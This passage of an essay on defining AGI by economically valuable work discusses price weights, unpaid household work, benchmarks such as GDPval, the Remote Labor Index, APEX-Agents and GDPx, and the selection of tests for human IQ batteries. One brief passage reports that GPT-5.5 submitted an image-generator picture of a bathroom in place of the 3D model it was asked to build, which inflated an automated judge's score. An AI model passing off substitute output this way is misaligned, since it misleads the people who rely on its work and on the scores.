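Here the spending ratio is spending on bookkeeping divided by spending on everything else, and the relative price is the new price of bookkeeping as a fraction of the old one, with other prices fixed. Before automation, bookkeeping gets half of all spending, so the ratio is 1. If the price falls by 90% and σ is 0.3, the ratio becomes 0.1^0.7, or about 0.2, and bookkeeping's share of spending drops to 17%. If σ is 1, the share stays at 50%. If σ is 2, it rises to 91%, because customers buy so much more bookkeeping that they spend more on it in total.

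Togelius's objection therefore needs σ to be below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily businesses substitute capital (machines, buildings and equipment) for labour. Computers seem consistent with a σ below 1. Their quality-adjusted prices were falling by about 24% a year in the late 1990s, according to the BEA. Jones and Tonetti show that the share of business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% over that period, but then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power had grown enormously. So a technology's share can grow for some years before the fall in its price outweighs the growth in its use.

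Automating new tasks also counteracts the effect of falling prices on capital's share of income. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes how machines take over more tasks while the tasks they already do get cheaper. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950, and that businesses have since automated roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year. In 2023, owners of capital received 42% of the sector's income. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same rate, that share would have fallen almost to zero.

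This is the bookkeeping example on the scale of a whole economy, but the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research list the tasks and judge when each became automated. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. When they halved the automation rate, that minimum fell to 0.1 points.

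### Can better weights solve the problem?

The simplest remedy is to freeze the weights at a base year. The bookkeeping system then keeps its 50% until its abilities change, and a developer can't lose points by making a product cheaper. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* defends the economic definition in a similar way. A word processor does a familiar set of office tasks well enough that companies stop hiring people to do them by hand, and AGI would do the same for a much larger set. This definition makes sense as long as everyone knows which tasks are in the set and which year they are taken from.

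But weights become absurd if the tester keeps them long enough. In the eighteenth century, 80% to 90% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. With weights from 1790, a set of modern farm machines might score over 80%, although they can do nothing but farm work. Any job that didn't exist in the base year would have a weight of zero. Jones and Tonetti avoid that problem in their model by treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks, so that a hand tool, an ox-drawn plough and a GPS-guided tractor are all ways of tilling the soil. A tester could similarly put a newer job such as rheumatology under "healing the sick", but then the tasks become too broad to test.

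The score also depends on how the tester uses old spending data. The IMF's *Updating the weights and linking series* describes two ways to use such data in a consumer price index. Statisticians can keep the old spending shares, or they can keep the old quantities and update their prices to the date when the index begins. Suppose a tester has spending data from before bookkeeping became cheap but publishes the benchmark afterwards. The system scores 50% if the tester keeps the spending shares, but 9% if the tester keeps the quantities and updates the prices.

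Statisticians usually deal with old weights by replacing them often. In a chained index, they use recent prices to calculate growth from each year to the next, and link the yearly results. Whelan, an economist at the Federal Reserve, explained that the US Department of Commerce switched to this method in 1996. For each pair of years, the department takes the geometric average of growth at the earlier prices and growth at the later ones. In the example, this turns growth of 70% and 45% into about 57%.

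Chaining gives a better growth rate, but a score is a share of a total, and the parts of a chained total don't generally sum to that total. In the example, the three kinds of work are still worth 100, 45 and 25, which sum to 170, but the chained total is about 157. If the tester divides each value by the chained total, the shares add up to 108%.

A tester could instead chain gains in ability, crediting each new skill at the weights in force when the system learns it. Suppose a system earns 50 points for bookkeeping before the price of bookkeeping falls. If it then learns design and later care, it earns another 31 and 56 points at the new weights, for a total of about 137 out of 100. A system that learned all three before the price fell would score exactly 100. Both systems can do the same work, but the first scores higher because it learned design and care after the price fell.

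A third reply is to ask what share of valuable work AI would do after the economy had adjusted. This stops farm machinery from counting as AGI, because people moved to other work that the machinery can't do. It also allows for new jobs, which frozen weights leave out. But someone has to predict a future economy's prices, jobs and spending, and the answer will depend on the economic model they use.

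A more serious difficulty is that a better machine can get a lower score. Suppose σ is 0.3 and the tester measures work by spending. In the example, a system that makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper gets 48% of spending, one that makes it 90% cheaper gets 17%, and one that makes it 99% cheaper gets 4%. Benjamin Jones similarly argues that if AI becomes extremely cheap and people still do some essential work, AI's share of income becomes very small. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines gradually take over nearly every task, but their share of income levels off at about a third, so by that measure they would never do most of the valuable work.

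Coey (2025) points out that an output's share of income can fall just when the output becomes abundant, so a small share doesn't mean that little has changed. A tester might therefore prefer to count the tasks AI does, regardless of what anyone pays for them, but would then have to decide what counts as one task. Measuring output by the human time it replaces doesn't help much, because a minute of multiplication on a smartphone would count as nearly a million years of human work.

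AI also might not do all the work it could do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can perform all economically valuable work and finds that some of the less essential work may still be left to people. A definition of ability should credit the system with that work, although a tester who counted only what AI would actually do would leave it out.

Of the three replies, frozen weights seem the most useful for comparing systems over a few years, as long as the tester states the base year and also reports the score with current weights. If the two scores differ widely, prices have changed too much for one number to be informative.

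### Work without a price

All of these methods start from prices, but a great deal of work has no price. BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* explains that GDP leaves out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare because they involve no market transaction. If two parents paid each other to look after each other's children, childcare would gain weight in a score based on pay, even though the children would need the same care as before. Scores based on wages, including GDPval's task values, have the same problem.

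Statistical agencies use the third-party criterion to decide which unpaid activities count as work. An activity counts if the household could hire someone else to do it and get the same benefit, so cooking dinner counts but sleeping and watching a film don't. The agencies then value the activity at either its replacement cost, which is what it would cost to hire someone to do it, or its opportunity cost, which is what the person could have earned by doing paid work instead. For 2019, Statistics Canada's *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household activities in Canada* put unpaid work at 25.2% of GDP by replacement cost and 37.2% by opportunity cost.

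*Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) found that in 2024, U.S. household production made up 16% of GDP extended to include it. Preparing meals was the largest part, at 24% of the household total, followed by housework at 19%. Home cooking accounted for 59% of the combined value added by households, restaurants and hotels, so a task battery that includes only paid cooking leaves out most of the cooking. The UK's Office for National Statistics valued unpaid household services in 2023 at £1.7 trillion, equal to 61% of GDP.

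A hypothetical system that can do 60% of paid work but no unpaid work, perhaps because it has no body, illustrates what these figures imply for the weights.

| Estimate | Unpaid work per 100 of GDP | System's score with unpaid work included |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgman, US, 2024 | 19 | 50% |
| Statistics Canada, replacement cost, 2019 | 25 | 48% |
| Statistics Canada, opportunity cost, 2019 | 37 | 44% |
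| ONS, UK, 2023 | 61 | 37% |

Under each of these estimates, including unpaid work lowers the system's score from well over half to barely half or less. The figures are rough because GDP includes income from owning machines and buildings as well as wages. If the tester compared unpaid work with wages alone, unpaid work would have a larger weight and the scores would be even lower.

The British and American estimates differ too much for the gap to come only from how people live, so some of it must come from the methods. Bridgman excludes commuting and adds the value of people's time, at market wages, to the cost of their equipment. For several services, the ONS instead values the amount of service provided at a market price, using taxi fares for travel and the cost of residential homes for adult care. A tester who includes unpaid work therefore still has to choose a method, and in this example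 the choice moves the score by up to 13 points.

These estimates also carry over the faults of market prices. If employers pay carers badly, replacement cost undervalues the unpaid care that families give. And if robots cut the price of a cleaner's hour by 90%, the estimated value of people's own cleaning would fall by the same proportion, even in homes without a robot, where the floors took just as long to clean as before.

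## How are tests built from paid work, and what do they show?

Nilsson's employment test would require trying an AI system in every job, which nobody can do. People who build tests from paid work instead sample tasks from a larger list, or task universe. Many use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks, skills and activities in each.

A tester can use the O*NET database to go from a family of jobs, such as business and financial operations, to an occupation, such as accountant, to a task, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The database also has survey ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used it to cover 1,016 occupations in 23 families, with about 5,800 tasks that involve a computer.

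But each O*NET task is only a one-line description. To turn "Prepare adjusting journal entries" into a test item, somebody has to supply a company's books and decide what the right entries are. One set of books might take a trainee ten minutes and another might be too hard for an experienced accountant, but both would have the same O*NET label. So even a tester who picked O*NET tasks at random would still have a lot of control over how hard the test was.

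### How three benchmarks chose their tasks

To build OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, then looked for the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector.

Ranking occupations by total wages can put a lower-paid occupation above a higher-paid one if it employs many more people. Two million clerks earning $40,000 each would rank above 100,000 surgeons earning $400,000 each, because the clerks earn $80 billion in total and the surgeons $40 billion.

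To decide whether an occupation was digital, Patwardhan and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o label each of its O*NET tasks as digital or not. They scored each task by averaging its ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, each as a fraction of the maximum. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total score. Suppose an occupation has two digital tasks that score 0.9 each and three physical ones that score 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The digital tasks account for 1.8 of the total 2.9, or 62%, so the occupation qualifies even though most of its tasks are physical.

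This process selected 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list while following World Health Organization standards.

OpenAI scores systems on a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation see the system's work next to a human expert's, without labels, and say which is better or call it a tie. The blinding is imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders also disagree quite often, with an average agreement of 71% when a tie from one grader and a win from another counts as half agreement.

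The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses completed work, most of it done for paying clients. The researchers considered O*NET but found it too generic for freelance projects. Its most detailed list of activities includes "Read materials to determine needed actions", which describes part of almost any office job. They instead used the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought past projects for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files that came with it and the freelancer's finished work.

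The final set has 240 projects from 23 of the 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team, physical labour or conversations with the client. They also left out anything evaluators couldn't look at or listen to in a web browser, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They dropped content writing partly because AI could already do many of those projects, a choice that lowers the score. The remaining projects are mostly design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

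*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers only three jobs, but in a more realistic setting. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing emails, spreadsheets and slide decks, an average of 166 files per project. For each job, the professionals then wrote 160 tasks that a system could do only by searching through these files. While writing, they could try a task on the best AI agents of the time (systems that use tools and work in many steps) and make it harder.

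Before writing the APEX-Agents tasks, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals in the three jobs. These professionals spent 47% of their time on core activities such as analysis and drafting. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. A system could therefore pass every task without showing that it could do the other work in these jobs, such as meetings and administration.

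### Do valuable tasks count for more?

Patwardhan and colleagues give each GDPval task a dollar value by multiplying the hours a professional takes to complete it by the median hourly wage in the professional's occupation. Across all 1,320 tasks, the values range from $8.53 to $32,029, with a mean of $391 and a median of $147.

A task's dollar value doesn't affect the headline result, which is the share of a system's deliverables that graders consider as good as the expert's or better. An $8 task would count as much as a $32,000 one. If OpenAI weighted the full set by value, the largest task would make up about 6% of the score, compared with 0.08% under equal weights. OpenAI uses the gold subset for the headline result, and the largest task there is worth $4,114. That task makes up 0.45% of the score, and would make up 4.7% if OpenAI weighted the subset by value.

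Weighting GDPval's tasks by value could change a system's score considerably. Of the 220 gold tasks, a quarter are worth less than $94, half less than $175, and three-quarters less than $386. The 165 least valuable tasks are therefore worth at most 55 × ($94 + $175 + $386), or about $36,000, out of a total of almost $88,000. A system that succeeded on all of those tasks and failed the other 55 would score 75% on GDPval, but no more than 41% if the tasks were weighted by value.

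Real systems probably show a weaker form of this pattern. The models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer. Since longer tasks tend to be worth more, weighting tasks by value would probably have lowered the models' scores.

GDPval uses GDP and wages to choose occupations, but its gold subset includes five tasks for each one, regardless of how much the occupation's workers earn in total.

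The Remote Labor Index also gives each project equal weight in its automation rate, but Mazeika and colleagues report results in dollars too. They credit a system with the freelancer's fee for each project it completes, up to a total of $143,991.

| System, October 2025 | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of all dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
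| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

Every system's score falls by more than half when projects are weighted by dollar value, because the systems mostly completed cheap ones. GPT-5 also overtakes Grok 4 despite completing fewer projects. A few more completed projects could change these rankings, since even Manus completed only about six. The dollar figures also depend heavily on a few large commissions. The most expensive project cost $22,500, so completing it alone would earn a system almost 16% of the total value.

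APEX-Agents gives its 480 tasks equal weight and assigns them no dollar values. Law, banking and consulting have 160 tasks each, so each job counts for a third of the score. At launch, Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0% and GPT-5.2 second with 23.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 was ahead in banking (27.3% to 26.7%) and consulting (22.7% to 19.3%), but Gemini was ahead in law (25.9% to 18.9%). Without the legal tasks, GPT-5.2 would have led by two points.

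Some benchmarks weight tasks by money. SWE-Lancer values each freelance software task at what the client paid for it, according to *DAYJOB* (2026). This is closer to what the OpenAI Charter means by economically valuable work, but it makes the result noisier when a few tasks account for much of the money. Publishing results with and without the weighting, as Mazeika and colleagues did, takes little extra work and lets readers see whether the weighting matters.

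### Why the scores were so far apart

By February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. All three benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, so someone who saw only one score could have concluded that AI could do most of that work or almost none of it. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares how the tests work.

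| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, revised to be hard for AI | Past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Video, images, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the expert's work | Meets every criterion on a list | As good as the freelancer's work |
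| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't explain the whole pattern, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower top score than GDPval. The definition of success explains part of that difference. A system can match an expert on GDPval even if both make mistakes, and 14 of the 74 points came from ties. On APEX-Agents, a system fails a task if it misses a single criterion. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria in an average task but fully completed only 24% of the tasks.

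A system taking APEX-Agents also has to find the right documents among files from unrelated projects, whereas GDPval supplies everything relevant with the request. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. The people who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could also make them harder after seeing what the agents got right, which would by itself have lowered the score.

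The Remote Labor Index was hard for language models mainly because of the kind of work it included. They were much better at reports than at animation, and the software they had to use made the projects harder. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that some systems used, so those systems had to use free alternatives. In the first round of tests, the systems also had only an hour to finish projects that took freelancers several days.

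None of the three scores is an estimate of how much paid work AI can do. Brand and Burnham expected high scores to mean that people delegate more of their work and spend more of their time checking it, without whole jobs disappearing. A calculation by Patwardhan and colleagues supports this. GPT-5 could produce a GDPval deliverable about 90 times faster than a professional, who needed an average of 404 minutes. But a professional then had to spend 109 minutes reviewing it, and GPT-5's work was good enough only 39% of the time. If the professional does the task from scratch whenever the model fails, the average time is

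4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the success rate were 74% and the review time stayed the same, the average time would be about 220 minutes, half of it spent on review.

A win rate also counts all failures equally. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and most often rated its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They rated roughly 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. An employer might reasonably reject a system with a high win rate because of these few failures, and multiplying hours by wages doesn't measure the harm they would cause.

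### What has changed since February 2026

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen the most. In October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

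Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the test conditions. Systems now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when they need one. A second AI agent criticises the work, and the first revises it before submission. The Center spent up to $150 per project on Fable 5 and $50 on the other models. These changes make sense for measuring what a system can do for a real client, but they mean the two scores come from different tests.

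The Center kept its human judges, and its results with an automated judge support that choice. It adjusted the automated judge until its verdicts matched human ones on earlier models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from the 3D model it was supposed to build. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI systems are still bad at operating that sort of software. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

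The GDPval and APEX-Agents figures predate the release of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are probably too low for current systems. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports newer APEX-Agents scores but warns that they are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, where models are run at maximum reasoning effort and with a later version of the test software.

### A sample of thousands of tasks

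GDPval has five gold tasks per occupation, too few to reveal much about any single job. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests far more tasks in much less depth. The first version, from spring 2026, covered more than 3,000 O*NET tasks and 17,000 evaluations. The July revision covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations of answers from 41 language models.

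Workers with experience of each task rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the answer was only minimally sufficient but a manager could use it without edits. The models reached that level 60% of the time, the quality of an average worker 49.7% of the time, and better-than-average quality 27% of the time.

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know how progress arrives. If it comes in "crashing waves", AI fails at nearly all tasks above a certain length and then, within a short time, succeeds at nearly all of them. If it comes as a "rising tide", AI improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. The difference lies in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which they describe with a logistic curve:

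P = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

P is the chance of success, T is the time a person needs, α sets the overall level and β sets the slope. When a task takes ten times as long, β is added to the log-odds of success. Mertens and colleagues estimated β at −0.27 for their tasks and at −1.08 from METR's data on software and research tasks. The table starts from the success rate that their curve gives for a one-hour task and shows what each slope implies for longer ones.

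| Human time | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

With the flatter slope, a task that takes a person two and a half working weeks is not much harder for AI than one that takes an hour, so Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress is mostly a rising tide. They think the slopes differ mainly because METR's tasks usually have definite right answers, such as finding a subtle bug, while most office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

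Other evidence is mixed on whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI systems succeeded slightly more often on longer tasks. On GDPval, they succeeded less often as length increased. Length seems to predict difficulty well in programming but poorly in work as varied as transcribing music and drawing floor plans.

The slope also affects a popular way of describing progress, which is how long it takes for the length of task that AI can do to double. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by |β| × log₁₀ 2, so if new models raise the log-odds by δ each month, then

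doubling time = |β| × log₁₀ 2 / δ

Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.7 months. With the same monthly improvement but METR's slope, it would be 10.8 months. A very short doubling time can therefore reflect a flat curve rather than fast progress, so they prefer to report success rates. Those rose from 60% to over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, the best models would succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. The forecast in the first version of the study was 80% to 95% by 2029.

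The sample is broad, but it includes only O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. The 69% success rate for installation, maintenance and repair, the highest of any job family, therefore covers only the parts of those jobs that involve text. Lawyers, whose work is mostly text, had the lowest rate, at 49.8%.

The tests were also much simpler than real work. All the information had to fit in the prompt, and answers could be no longer than 700 words. The models could not open files or ask questions. The overall 60% includes results from small and old models, and the newest results are from 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, where systems can use professional software for hours, the top score rose by almost 39 points in about thirteen months, compared with 8 to 10 points a year in the O*NET study. Scores may rise slowly for written answers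 and much faster for work that depends on tools, although better test conditions account for some of the rise.

### Should the tasks represent the whole economy?

Most benchmark builders haven't tried to represent paid work as a whole. When Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O*NET, they found that most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. They classified 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involved it. Legal work was 70% digital and made up 0.3% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience, because a computer can easily check whether a program runs, but not whether a manager made a good decision.

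They concede that progress in software can help in other fields. But developers usually train their systems to do well on benchmarks, so the systems can end up weak at whatever the benchmarks leave out. And how well a system programs doesn't show whether it can do "most economically valuable work."

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to fill the gaps. It uses O*NET and the federal list of occupations to define 55 fields of digital work, without ranking them by economic size. Professionals supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks, and the paper describes 1,490 task instances. Computer programs check most of the results, so Sun and colleagues reject any task that can be checked only by asking a model whether the result looks right. Checking results this way makes scoring cheaper and more consistent, but excludes work such as designing an original game,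 which has no reference answer.

Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields on its list of types of work, because the list was drawn up for that benchmark. By the same list, GDPval covers 16 fields (29%) and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Wang and colleagues used a different list and found that GDPval covers 47.8% of work domains. The share of work that a benchmark covers therefore depends on how the work is divided, as does the share of tasks AI can do.

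GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software had the paper's best score, 24.0%. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the hardest, so the overall score depends on how many tasks Sun and colleagues put in each group. A later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. Version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Snorkel AI describes as having 122 reference tasks, uses yet another set of public tasks.

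In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark called GDPx and rejected the idea of representative coverage. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam "make the mistake" of choosing domains by their share of GDP or from O*NET. They say that AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best model, so anyone tracking frontier progress should test the work where better models matter most. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate. Its 206 tasks cover 11 domains, including chip design, biology, cybersecurity, finance, law and AI research.

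This argument is still economic, but it concerns marginal value instead of total value. An estate agent who already gets a good property description from a cheap model gains little from an expensive one, even though property is a huge industry. A slightly better chip design could be worth millions. For a company deciding which model to buy for difficult research, GDPx is probably more useful than GDPval.

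It is also much harder. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, with 12%. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The top score on GDPval was 74% in February, which leaves less room to tell new models apart.

Despite Kan and colleagues' argument, representative coverage still makes sense for measuring how much of the economy's work AI can do. Easy and routine tasks belong in that sample because people spend much of their time on them. A system could score 100% on GDPx and still be unable to run a benefits office. Choosing domains by marginal value also leaves more to the tester's judgement, because there are public tables of wages but not of how much a better model is worth in each field.

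Even within the 11 domains, the ranking depends on what the tester wants to know. Some models have safety filters that block certain requests, which lowers their scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI do what people intend). Kan and colleagues published a second leaderboard that leaves out those domains and gives partial credit in law and finance, and they think a case can be made for either leaderboard. A customer who needs help with biology has good reason to count a refusal as a failure, but someone who wants to measure ability does not, because a system may refuse a task it could do.

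## How do psychologists choose tests for a human battery?

Benchmarks built from paid work can give very different impressions of the same AI system. Intelligence tests for people are more consistent, even though their developers have a lot of freedom in choosing tasks. The WISC-V, a widely used test for children, has ten primary subtests, including vocabulary, copying patterns with blocks and repeating lists of digits. According to *Structural validity of the German WISC-V beyond primary assessment*, only seven of the ten count towards the full-scale IQ. The American edition has 16 subtests in all, and the German one has 15 because its developers dropped Picture Concepts. Psychologists accept such differences because they have good evidence that batteries with different tests rank people in nearly the same order.

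### How a general factor comes out of test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904 and proposed that every test measures a general factor, g, plus something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If two tests share nothing except g, their correlation is the product of their loadings:

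r₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

An invented battery of four tests shows how to find the loadings.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |
| Loading on g | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Nobody can observe g directly, so the loadings in the last row have to come from the correlations above them. Vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at a₁a₂ and with puzzles at a₁a₃. Multiplying these and dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, a₂a₃, leaves only a₁²:

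a₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.80, and dividing its other correlations by 0.80 gives the remaining loadings. These loadings also predict the correlations not used in the calculation. Digit span, for example, should correlate with arithmetic at 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, and it does. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table.

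The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) that g accounts for. Here it is 64% for vocabulary, 25% for digit span and about 44% on average. For real intelligence tests, it is usually 40% to 60%, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021).

The choice of tests can distort a loading. Suppose the tester replaces arithmetic with reading comprehension, which also has a loading of 0.70 but shares verbal skill with vocabulary, so the two correlate at 0.70 instead of 0.56. The same calculation now gives vocabulary a loading of 0.89, although the vocabulary test hasn't changed. The tester can detect the problem by repeating the calculation with puzzles and digit span, which still gives 0.80. When different sets of tests give vocabulary different loadings, one factor isn't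 enough to explain the correlations.

Psychologists deal with this by adding broad factors, such as verbal ability, between g and the individual tests. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which depends on what they have learned. As Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) recount in *More than "just 1 g"?*, later work by John Horn and John Carroll led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. This model usually has three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as processing speed and short-term memory in the middle, and g at the top.

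A test builder can use CHC theory as a checklist. The IDS-2, a German-language test for people aged 5 to 20, covers seven broad abilities with two subtests each. But Conway and colleagues warn that CHC describes how scores vary together, not how people solve problems. So it can show a test builder that a battery has no memory tests, but it doesn't explain how people remember things.

### Why the particular tests may not matter

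Spearman called his principle for choosing tests "the indifference of the indicator". Jensen (1984) explains it to mean that a tester could measure general intelligence (g) with an endless variety of tests. Researchers rely on this principle when they combine studies. Haworth (2009) pooled six twin studies from four countries. The studies had used different tests, and Haworth calculated a g score within each one.

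Psychologists combine many tests so that each test's peculiarities matter less in the total. Boring explained in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that special abilities are unrelated and so "are supposed to cancel out" when a tester adds up the scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect.

Take two batteries of n tests each, with no test in common. Every score has a variance of 1, and any two tests correlate at r. The total for each battery has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r. The covariance of the two totals is n²r, because each of the n tests in one battery pairs with each of the n tests in the other. The correlation between the totals is the covariance divided by the variance:

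R = n²r / (n + n(n − 1)r) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a modest correlation of 0.3 between tests, the totals agree as follows.

| Tests in each battery | Correlation between totals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.94 |

Two batteries of ten tests can therefore rank people quite similarly even if they have no tests in common. Adding tests also improves accuracy by less as a battery grows, which helps explain why a battery can be short. Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, cite an earlier finding that accuracy begins to level off at about four subtests, though the most accurate scores came from 12 or 13 varied subtests with high loadings.

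This formula assumes that tests in the same battery are no more alike than tests in different batteries. If tests correlate at r within each battery but only at c across batteries, the formula becomes

R = nc / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose one battery has ten verbal tests and another has ten spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6, and verbal tests correlate with spatial ones at 0.3. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at 0.47, and adding more tests of the same kinds can never raise this above 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A tester therefore needs to include different kinds of tests as well as a large number of them.

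### What happened when people took several batteries

The strongest evidence for Spearman's principle comes from people who took several complete batteries. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, used results from 436 adults aged 18 to 79 in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which also tested some of the twins' spouses and other relatives. The participants spent a week on psychological and medical tests, including 42 mental tests from three batteries:

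- The Comprehensive Ability Battery had 14 tests and emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge.
- The Hawaii Battery, with some additions, had 17 tests and emphasised nonverbal reasoning and picturing patterns.
- The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale had 11 tests and was more balanced, with mostly free answers instead of multiple choice.

Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each battery, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

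This result comes from a more demanding comparison than earlier studies made, because the three batteries used different tasks. Earlier studies extracted g from the same tests in different ways, and Johnson and colleagues object that the resulting agreement may be a mathematical necessity. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that two weighted totals of the same positively correlated scores become almost perfectly correlated as the number of scores grows, provided all the weights are positive. If each of the three batteries had measured a different general ability, tests would have correlated less across batteries than their loadings predicted.

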